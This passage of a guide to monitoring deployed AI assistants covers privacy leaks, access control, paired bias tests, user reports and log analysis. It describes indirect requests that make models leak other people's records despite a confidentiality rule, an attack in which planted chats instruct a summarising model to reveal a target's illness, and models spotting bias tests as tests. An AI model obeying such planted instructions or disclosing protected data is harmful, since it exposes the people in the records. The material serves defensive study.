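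A user's claims about themselves cannot replace a login. Otroshi Shahreza tested how models respond to requests from users who claim to be an authorised representative but are logged in as someone else. Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, disclosed the requested record in about 90% of cases. Google's Gemma 4 12B did so in 84% of cases when it answered directly, but in only 3% when it reasoned first.

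A language model can act as the contextual detector by judging whether a reply reveals something it should not, given the reader's role and the rules on disclosure. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a model judge with explicit privacy rules agreed with human reviewers on 92% of 50 tasks and on 95.5% of the 157 protected details in them. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a judge that checked whether a given item had been disclosed agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time.

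Even people often disagree about such cases. For *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight people labelled the same ten items for three degrees of disclosure: certain, inferred and based on a stereotype. Any two people agreed only 57% to 66% of the time, depending on the degree. Labelled examples seem to make judgements more consistent. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), model judges agreed with each other more often after seeing how people had labelled other replies to the same scenario. The association could therefore write down who may see which information, and add difficult cases with the right decision for each.

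Some disclosures are permitted but unnecessary, such as mentioning a tenant's illness to a plumber who only needs her address. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that models were adequate at spotting personal data but much worse at judging which details a question required. Training can improve this judgment. In *CAPID* (2026), fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy at judging relevance from 51% to 93%.

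### A confidentiality rule as the only defence

A deployer could instead tell the model to keep other people's data confidential. Otroshi Shahreza tested this approach on Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model, and on models from five other families. Each system prompt contained three synthetic records, one for the logged-in user and two for other people. The records included addresses, social security numbers and diagnoses. The prompt also contained a rule that allowed the model to disclose personal data only to the person concerned, but no filter or access control supported this rule.

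The 90 scenarios covered five settings, including a hospital and a tax office. The rule was in German, French or Italian, and the requests were in one of those languages or in English, Romansh or Swiss German. Some were direct requests for another person's data, and others presented the disclosure as part of a routine clerical task. None used technical tricks. The table shows results for the larger model in each family and for the smaller Apertus, all answering without a separate reasoning stage.

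| Model | Direct requests that leaked | Indirect requests that leaked | Indirect, with a stricter rule | Correct yes-or-no answers about a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8% | 62% | 50% | 92% |
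| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 27% | 15% | 72% |

Apertus 70B would have looked fairly safe in a test with only direct requests. The stricter rule explicitly prohibited the kind of disclosure that the indirect requests sought, but Apertus still leaked in most cases in all six languages. Its developers had removed personal data from its training set and used a method that reduces word-for-word memorisation, but these precautions do not protect records that a deployer places in the input.

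The last column covers answers that contain no identifier. Guessing would be right about half the time, but Apertus scored 93%, so its answers revealed what was in the record. Gemma 4 31B did no better than chance on diagnoses, but when asked whether another person was older than the user, it was right in 96% of the cases it answered. A filter that looks for names and numbers cannot detect a leak when the answer is just "yes". A detector needs the question, the reader's identity and the record to do so.

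A refusal can also reveal information. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning switched on, refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who did not. It usually answered "no" for the others, so a user could treat a refusal as a probable "yes". To avoid this, a service has to decide whether to refuse before the model sees the record, based on the user's rights and the type of question.

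These results come from synthetic records and from models without a real service's other safeguards, so they do not show how often deployed assistants leak. Gemma's results show that some models follow such a rule far better than others. But a deployer would have to repeat the tests for every new model and every type of request, and Gemma's answers about age show how easily a test can miss a type of request.

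### Leaks in reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users may not see this text, but some services display it, store it in logs or send it back to the model with the next message. Otroshi Shahreza found that 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Reasoning can make a service look safer than it is, because protected data can appear in the reasoning even when the answer contains none. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies contained such data in the answer or the reasoning. The reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B almost never leaked protected data in its answers, but half of its replies contained some when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their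 reasoning did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any model tested.

A smaller Olmo model repeated other people's records in its reasoning for up to 32% of questions that had nothing to do with personal data, such as one about a deadline for a form. In 57 conversations, the model included a record in its reasoning but withheld it from its first answer. In 8 of these, it disclosed part of that record in its second answer.

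Deployers should therefore check reasoning text with the same detectors as answers, restrict access to it in logs, and remove it from the conversation history where the service allows this. But detection is harder in reasoning text. The two judges agreed with Otroshi Shahreza's check on only 74% and 85% of the reasoning texts, partly because the judges also counted harmless mentions, such as a diagnosis the user had named in the question.

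### Access control before retrieval

The safest way to stop an assistant from telling a user about a neighbour's arrears is to keep the neighbour's file out of the model's input. Before retrieval, the application code can check which documents the user may see and search only those. The model then has nothing to leak from the other files, whether by answering an indirect request, confirming a guess or writing out its reasoning.

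AWS's *Protect sensitive data in RAG applications with Amazon Bedrock* describes a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system in which staff label each document before it enters the search index. When a user logs in and asks a question, the search returns only documents whose labels match the user's role, and a filter then checks the reply. AWS's example has two roles, administrators and everyone else. These would separate the association's staff from its tenants, but the labels would also have to include the tenancy number to separate one tenant from another.

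Someone has to label every document and update the labels when a tenant moves out or an employee changes jobs. A wrong label can expose a file or hide one that a user needs. Many documents also contain information meant for different readers. If the arrears panel's minutes discuss ten tenants, the association has to split the minutes, mask parts of them or withhold them from all ten. Srivastav and colleagues consider such fine-grained permissions impractical for organisations with millions of documents.

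One study trained models to adjust the detail of each answer to the reader's role, while leaving the full documents in the input. Between 53% and 90% of disclosures were appropriate, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods. Even in the best result, one in ten disclosures was inappropriate, which may be tolerable for sales forecasts but not for medical diagnoses or rent arrears.

Access control also makes the assistant less useful. If a tenant asks how long repairs usually take, the assistant cannot calculate an average from records it cannot access. The association can calculate the average separately and give the assistant only the result, but it has to do this for each such question it wants the assistant to answer.

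Leaving these decisions to the model has drawbacks too. Fu and colleagues gave nine models simulated office tasks in which some of the retrieved information was necessary and some was unsuitable for the recipient. The models disclosed something unsuitable in 16% to 51% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53% of the necessary information. The tests included no models more recent than GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and newer ones may do better.

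### Testing whether a leak came from memorised text

Access control cannot block information that the model memorised in training. To find out whether a leak came from training data, a tester repeats the request in a new session, with retrieval, web search and conversation memory switched off and personal data removed from the system prompt. The request itself must not contain the leaked detail.

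Otroshi Shahreza ran a control of this kind on seven models. With no records in the input, none of them reproduced a protected detail, whether the requests were direct or indirect. This was expected because the records were invented and could not have been in the training data. If the details belonged to a real person, a model might or might not reproduce them.

If the detail disappears, it probably came from the input. But replies vary, so one attempt is not enough. If the model produces the detail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

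1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a detail appears in 1% of responses, a tester has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The tester should also vary the wording of the prompt. If the suspected source is a web page, the tester can give the model the text just before the private passage and see whether it reproduces the passage word for word.

A detail that reappears may still be a guess. Suppose the model again generates the claim that a named teacher has diabetes, a common condition. The tester can ask the same question about invented teachers with similar names. If the model generates the claim about them just as often, the original claim was probably a guess. An exact nine-digit account number is much stronger evidence of memorisation, because a random guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

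An organisation with access to the model's token probabilities can run a more sensitive test. It calculates how likely the model is to produce the real phone number, then does the same for 9,999 invented numbers of the same form. If the model had never encountered the real number, that number would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first. This test can reveal memorisation even if the number never appears in an ordinary reply. A developer can also search the training data for the passage, but a match shows only that the model could have memorised it, so extraction tests are still necessary.

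## Detecting bias and discrimination

A toxicity filter misses most discrimination because it checks each reply separately. For example, a recruitment assistant's polite rejection of an applicant named Fatima contains no insult, slur or threat. A reviewer can see the unequal treatment only by comparing it with the reply to another applicant, Emily.

Filters also miss much of the prejudice that does appear in text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a set of texts that mostly demean groups without using slurs, the services missed 33% to 75% of the hateful ones.

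### Building a paired test

Researchers borrowed the paired test from studies of human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to an experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, in which fictitious applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To test an assistant this way, a tester writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, collects many replies to each, scores them and compares the scores within each pair.

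The result of a bias test can depend on how the test signals the user's demographic group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, dialect, earlier chats or an explicit statement. Names and earlier chats produced little or no average difference between the groups, while dialect and explicit statements often produced a difference. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the difference also depended on the cue. A tester who used only names could therefore miss differences in how a model treats people based on their dialect.

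A name can also suggest class or age, so a test needs several names for each group. The model has to recognise the marker too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models which group each of 504 CVs signalled. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. Finding no difference for a marker that the model often fails to recognise is little evidence of equal treatment.

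The two requests must differ only in the marker and use the same system prompt, retrieved documents and model version. Changing the title "Mr" to "Mrs", for example, changes more than gender, because only "Mrs" indicates marital status.

The tester needs many samples because replies vary. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets teaching projects and a man gets engineering projects, the pair looks like stereotyping. But if the model uses each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of all pairs will look like this and another quarter will show the reverse. Only a large sample can show whether one pattern is more common than the other.

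Decisions and salaries are easy to score. For free text, a person or a model judge has to compare the replies, preferably without knowing which group received which reply. When Eloundou and colleagues told their judge model which reply went to which group, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups from the judge reduced the problem.

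### What the measures mean

Suppose a tester sends the recruitment assistant 2,000 CVs, each once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B, and gets these results:

| | B recommended | B not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **A recommended** | 780 | 180 |
| **A not recommended** | 100 | 940 |

The assistant recommends 960 candidates from group A (48%) and 880 from group B (44%). The effect is four percentage points, so names from group A lead to four more recommendations per 100 CVs.

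McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the 280 pairs in which the decisions differ, because the other 1,720 show no preference. If the group made no difference, about 140 of the 280 pairs should favour each side. If *b* is the number of pairs that favour A and *c* the number that favour B, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (180 − 100)² / (180 + 100) = 80² / 280 ≈ 22.9

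Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 22.9 or more about twice in a million tests. The gap is therefore almost certainly real. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 22.3.

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, which depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, 18 would favour A and 10 would favour B. The gap would still be four points, but the statistic would be only 2.3, so chance would be a plausible explanation. A very large test can give a high value even when the gap is too small to matter. A confidence interval shows both the size of the gap and the precision of the estimate. In the original example, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 points.

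The ratio of the two rates is 44 / 48, or about 0.92. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method disadvantages a group. The assistant passes, although it treats identical CVs differently. The rule was designed for real applicants and allows for differences in their qualifications, which a paired test has already excluded. The ratio also depends on how selective the assistant is. If the rates were 10% and 6%, the gap would still be four points, but the ratio would be 0.6 and the assistant would fail.

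These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the tester made all 2,000 pairs from 50 CVs, one unusual CV could affect 40 of them. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, so they estimated the margin of error by resampling whole advertisements rather than individual pairs.

### False alarms and insensitive tests

In the example, the assistant made different decisions in 14% of the pairs. The name may not have caused all of these differences, because the assistant might also change its decision if it received the same CV twice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) calls the rate of such changes the noise floor, and cites a study in which a clinical assistant changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. The tester can measure the noise floor by sending some requests twice, unchanged.

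Making many comparisons can also cause false alarms. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 69 apparently significant differences. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and no difference remained significant.

A test can also be too obvious to reveal bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four profiles that were identical except for the names. The models always declared a tie. They also declared a tie when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not evidence of special care about race. When asked what such requests were for, the models identified them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.

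When the profiles also differed in quality, the models' answers included this explanation unprompted only 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave each group an equal share of strong and weak profiles and of positions in the list. Order mattered because candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any group difference in the study.

They also planted artificial disparities to check what the test could detect. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A deployer can run the same check by altering a known share of the test results before analysis. If the analysis misses a planted gap large enough to matter, a finding of "no difference" does not rule out a real gap of that size.

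### Findings from chats, hiring, lending and health

An October 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues was the first large fairness evaluation to use real chats. It drew on 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written up to January 2024. The researchers removed personal details and had OpenAI's models answer the prompts for users with various names. GPT-4o then estimated how often the replies matched a harmful stereotype and how often they matched its reverse. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first to cancel out random differences.

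For gender, this net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for all six models. It was higher for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and was below 1% for the others. The study found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race.

The findings on race are less certain because the judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. The method also cannot detect worse service for people who write in a dialect, because it changes the stored name but not the user's writing. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested the effect of dialect by converting questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English into African American or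 Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points on two benchmarks.

The direction of hiring bias has changed between generations of models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of them also favoured women.

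Keita and colleagues found the opposite pattern for gender when they asked models about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary while acting as a recruiter or a senior expert. Estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. However, the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". A smaller test separated the two influences. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

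The models in that study were mostly older. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. The test was sensitive enough to rule out, in hiring, gaps of the size reported in earlier research, but it could not do so for rankings in lending and triage.

Some small models still show large gaps. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, presented 8,373 real mortgage applications to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each application appeared once with data from its original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority, and once with data from a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B approved 45.3% of applications with data from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 66.0% of the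 same applications with data from white ones, a ratio of 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The prompts gave the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. But the study also shows why a test should cover more than decisions. Mistral 7B rejected almost the same share of applications from both types of neighbourhood, yet when it rejected both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. An applicant may have to address each reason before trying again.

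Studies of bias in health care have produced conflicting results. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 pain cases, varying the patient's race and sex. They found no overall difference between groups in pain ratings or opioid recommendations, but they could rule out small differences only in the ratings. Model and settings mattered far more. The share of replies that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

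By contrast, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that found differences between groups in all nine models tested. They presented 1,000 emergency cases in 32 social and demographic variations, and the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Both findings can be correct because the studies examined different decisions and identities. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that models differed even when given the same task. Of the three Chinese models in that study, Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women and more transfers for uninsured patients.

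The form of the question may matter in public services too. Vohra and Ravikiran summarise a study by Lukk in which models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when they rated requests individually, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. A housing association that uses an assistant to prioritise repairs should therefore test it on repair requests, in the same format as the live service, and repeat the test when the model changes.

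### Monitoring when group membership is unknown

In paired tests, the tester chooses the requests. Live traffic can reveal problems with requests nobody thought to test, but most services do not know which groups their users belong to. They can estimate group membership from names, ask users in a survey or compare complaint rates.

Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats in 2024. Names are also imperfect indicators of ethnicity, and misclassifying users usually makes a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a name list sorts users into two groups, and 80% of the users in each group really belong there while the rest belong to the other. If one group actually receives unhelpful replies 10 percentage points more often than the other, the measured gap will be (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points.

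Neighbourhoods can also serve as a proxy for group membership, but residents of the same area can belong to different groups. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles and found that emotion detectors identified more anger in areas with a higher proportion of African American residents. Such a pattern can show where to look for bias, but not how a detector treats any particular person.

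A measured gap may also reflect differences in what users ask. If one group asks about eviction more often and the assistant gives cautious answers on that subject, the group will receive more cautious answers even if the assistant's answers don't depend on who is asking. The association can compare users who ask similar questions. It can also replay users' requests with only the marker changed, as OpenAI did with names.

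In a survey, users can state their own group. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a survey in which people pasted the same 13 questions into a chatbot, using their own accounts if they had them, so the answers could reflect each person's settings and saved memories. But volunteers may differ from other users, and small groups may supply too few answers for a reliable comparison. A difference in answers may also come from something a user asked the chatbot to remember, such as a preference for short answers.

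Complaint rates are the easiest measure to collect but probably the most misleading for detecting discrimination, because users cannot see the replies that others receive. People also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose group A receives 100 bad replies and complains about 10% of them, while group B receives 300 and complains about 2%. Group A then makes ten complaints and group B makes six, although B received three times as many bad replies. Complaints can provide cases for a paired test, but a low complaint rate does not show that a group is treated fairly.

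### Bias in detectors and model judges

Tools for detecting harm can themselves treat groups differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on classifiers trained to detect offensive posts. One study found that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

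Newer evidence also suggests that some detectors are biased against African American English. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), a widely used toxicity model gave African American English scores 1.8 times as high as standard American English on average. SpanEmo, one of the emotion detectors tested in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, wrongly found anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many features of African American English. African American speakers of the dialect supplied the reference labels for the second group.

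Detectors may also flag harmless text because it names a group. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. A filter with this fault would block a tenant's questions about Jewish holidays even if the assistant itself behaved fairly. Services may have changed since those tests in 2024, but a deployer can repeat the check with harmless sentences from its own subject area.

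A filter can have a low false positive rate and still miss abuse. For example, one that works poorly in Arabic may flag almost nothing in that language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual models, on hateful texts and similar but harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system distinguished hateful from harmless texts less accurately than individual native speakers did. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. When deployers check each language separately, they should therefore measure both false positives and missed abuse, and include dialects.

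Model judges have similar faults. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which predict human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream white English, and often scored the mainstream version higher.

The direction of a judge's bias is hard to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), however, judges gave Hindi and Hebrew higher scores than Italian, French and Spanish for the same content, so no single adjustment can correct both patterns.

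A biased judge can create or hide a gap in a paired test. Suppose an assistant gives equally good answers in two languages, but the judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer. The test will then show a half-point advantage for Hindi speakers. If the Hindi answers are instead half a point worse, the test will show no gap. To detect this bias, the tester can translate the same answers into both languages, have fluent speakers confirm that they are equally good, and check whether the judge scores them equally.

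### Which differences are unfair

A paired test can show that replies differ between groups, but not whether they should differ. Many researchers treat any difference as bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 took this approach. It has clear advantages for tasks such as hiring, because two identical CVs deserve the same decision and the tester does not have to judge which group deserves help. Gao and colleagues apply the principle in both directions, so a preference for Black-sounding names also counts as a failure of equal treatment.

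Wang and colleagues object that some correct answers depend on the group. For example, US conscription law applies to men but not women. If a shop bans headwear, US law may require it to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that gives the same answer in both cases may pass a conventional bias test while giving wrong legal information.

They therefore built tests with 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. Each question offers two groups and a "no difference" option. On the first half, the score is the share of questions for which the model picks the correct group, so guessing gives one in three. A second score measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. In their experiments with ten models, some existing methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognising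 relevant differences.

Some of these questions have factual answers, while others depend on values. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, whether employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts. A company that supports such efforts and one that opposes them could disagree about whether the same reply is biased. More data will not settle this, so an organisation has to state which principle it applies.

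The dispute extends to personalisation. Eloundou and colleagues found that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. They acknowledge that such tailoring may make replies more useful to users on average. The case against it is that a name does not reliably reveal a person's background, let alone their tastes. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) accepts demographic tailoring only when the user explicitly asks for it.

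*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) provides some support for this caution. Giving models a demographic profile of the user led to stereotyped replies, and adding the person's real conversation history partly offset the effect. This suggests an assistant should rely on what users have said about their own preferences before guessing from their demographic group. But it does not justify ignoring relevant facts a user has stated.

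The housing association can apply this distinction to each task. If a tenant says she uses a wheelchair and asks about available flats, the assistant should prioritise accessible ones. If it knows only that a tenant's name is Fatima, it should give her the same list it would give Emily. The association can test both situations by using some pairs where the replies should match and others where they should differ. An assistant that ignores everything it knows about tenants would pass the first set but fail the second.

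## Gathering reports, sampling logs and escalating cases

Filters and paired tests mostly find the kinds of harm they were designed to find. An organisation learns about other faults from users, staff, people named in replies and outside researchers, or by studying its logs. Each source misses different cases, and every confirmed fault has to reach someone who can act on it.

### Reports from users, staff and people named in replies

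A report button under each reply lets users flag anything a chat service displays, but most have little reason to press it. Rao and colleagues, who held workshops on monitoring for NIST, quote a participant who warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. They also cite Dai and colleagues, who note that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Users also report only what they notice and object to, so a tenant who enjoys reading about a neighbour's debts may not report it.

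Some replies have no human reader. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives irrelevant answers to 15% of requests. People see only a tenth of these answers because other programs use the rest automatically. A sudden rise in poor ratings can still reveal such a fault, but training a model on users' ratings can also cause harm.

Staff who use an assistant at work are often the first to see its drafts. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells them to check every draft for real people's names, project names and folder paths, and for whether it portrays some groups more favourably than others. It advises them not to use a draft that seems biased and to consult experts. The guide gives no place to report the fault, so following it protects an employee's own document while others may still get the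 same biased draft. Staff may also use AI through personal accounts, which leaves the employer without a log.

People named in replies can be harmed the most and have the fewest ways to complain. The housing association's assistant told a neighbour about Amina Warsame's arrears. She wasn't part of that conversation, so she can't use the report button under the reply, and she may hear about the disclosure weeks later. The association therefore needs a complaint form that works without an account and accepts vague reports, such as "your chatbot is telling people about my rent".

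Staff then have to confirm that the complainant is Amina, because a stranger could otherwise use the form to find out what the association knows about her. They also have to search the logs for her name, address and tenancy number, and reply without revealing who asked about her. They should record when the complaint arrived, since it may start a legal deadline.

### Reports from outside researchers

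Outside researchers test systems deliberately, so they find faults that ordinary users rarely trigger, but many companies give them no way to report those faults. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems.

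Policies that mention AI cover data breaches more often than offensive or biased text. All nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in only 10 of 22 mentions, and invented content in one of seven. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with these policies involved harmful content. Some companies, including Google, direct reports of excluded problems to a separate channel.

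Eight companies excluded some AI problems because the reporter could not show enough impact, seven because they considered the behaviour normal, and five because nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. The last reason suits ordinary software better than language models, because a model may disclose an address in only one of a hundred attempts.

In a March 2025 paper that Rao and colleagues cite, Shayne Longpre and other researchers identified two wider gaps. No central body received reports of AI flaws, and the industry lacked the infrastructure to respond jointly to serious ones. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing systems. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Most forms had a field for the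 model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed both.

The experts disagreed about the ideal form because reporters wanted it short, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues designed a form with six required fields and further questions that are asked only where they apply. One report can go to several developers and incident databases, which helps when the same flaw affects many models. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

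Outside researchers also cannot test what they cannot reach. A researcher without a tenancy would never see how the association's assistant handles tenants' files.

### Looking for patterns in logs

Logs also cover the conversations that nobody complains about, but there are usually too many to read, and they contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without showing analysts the conversations themselves. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any that still contain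 private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic used Clio to find weaknesses in its filters. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for groups of conversations in which these ratings disagreed with the filters. In a group about role-play with sensitive themes, the filters had flagged only 31% of conversations. The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details.

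Clio cannot find a single rare case, however serious, and it cannot prove that a type of harm is absent. A group of conversations about rent arrears would look ordinary even if one reply disclosed a neighbour's debt. Anthropic also had to weaken Clio's privacy protections to investigate abuse. It dropped the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it allowed a small number of authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts.

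The tool is now called Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team when they show violations of its rules. It also acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them.

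The groups also tend to exaggerate harm. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against basing strong claims about how common a harm is on the groups. The pilot also excluded business customers and requests from other companies' software, so it would not have covered a chatbot like the housing association's.

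Even grouped summaries can reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, which held invented medical chats mixed with real conversations on other subjects. The simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats with the same details so that Clio would group them with the target's chat. The planted chats also instructed the summarising model to reveal the illness. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results.

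Anthropic considers planted chats impractical on its live service because an attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge number. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider planted chats, but their own attack worked less often when the log contained 100,000 chats, which partly supports Anthropic's argument. The housing association's much smaller log offers less of this protection, so the association should keep any such summaries internal.

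### Estimating what the filter missed

To find out how common a harm is, an organisation can have people read a random sample of replies. The service in the earlier example sends 1,000,000 replies a day, and its filter flags 10,890 of them, 900 correctly. If the filter's recall is 90%, as its supplier advertises, it misses 100 harmful replies a day. To check this, the organisation draws 10,000 of the 989,110 unflagged replies at random, and reviewers find four harmful ones.

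estimated number missed = (4 / 10,000) × 989,110 ≈ 400

estimated recall = 900 / (900 + 400) ≈ 69%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four harmful replies. The 95% range for the number missed is about 110 to 1,010, which puts recall between 47% and 89%. The advertised 90% is just outside this range. If the filter had missed only 100 harmful replies, a sample of this size would contain about one of them on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

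A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read. At a minute per reply, 10,000 replies take about 170 hours. If reviewers found 40 harmful replies among 100,000, the estimate would still be about 400, with a range of roughly 280 to 540, but the reading would take about 1,700 hours. If they found none in a sample of 10,000, the filter could still have missed up to about 300.

The organisation can use reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily from replies that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose it reads 5,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged replies and 5,000 of the other 939,110. Each harmful reply in the first sample represents 10, while each one in the second represents about 188. Counting them equally would make harm look far more common than it is.

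Random sampling does not replace paired tests, because reviewers still read each reply on its own.

### Reviewer errors, privacy and backlogs

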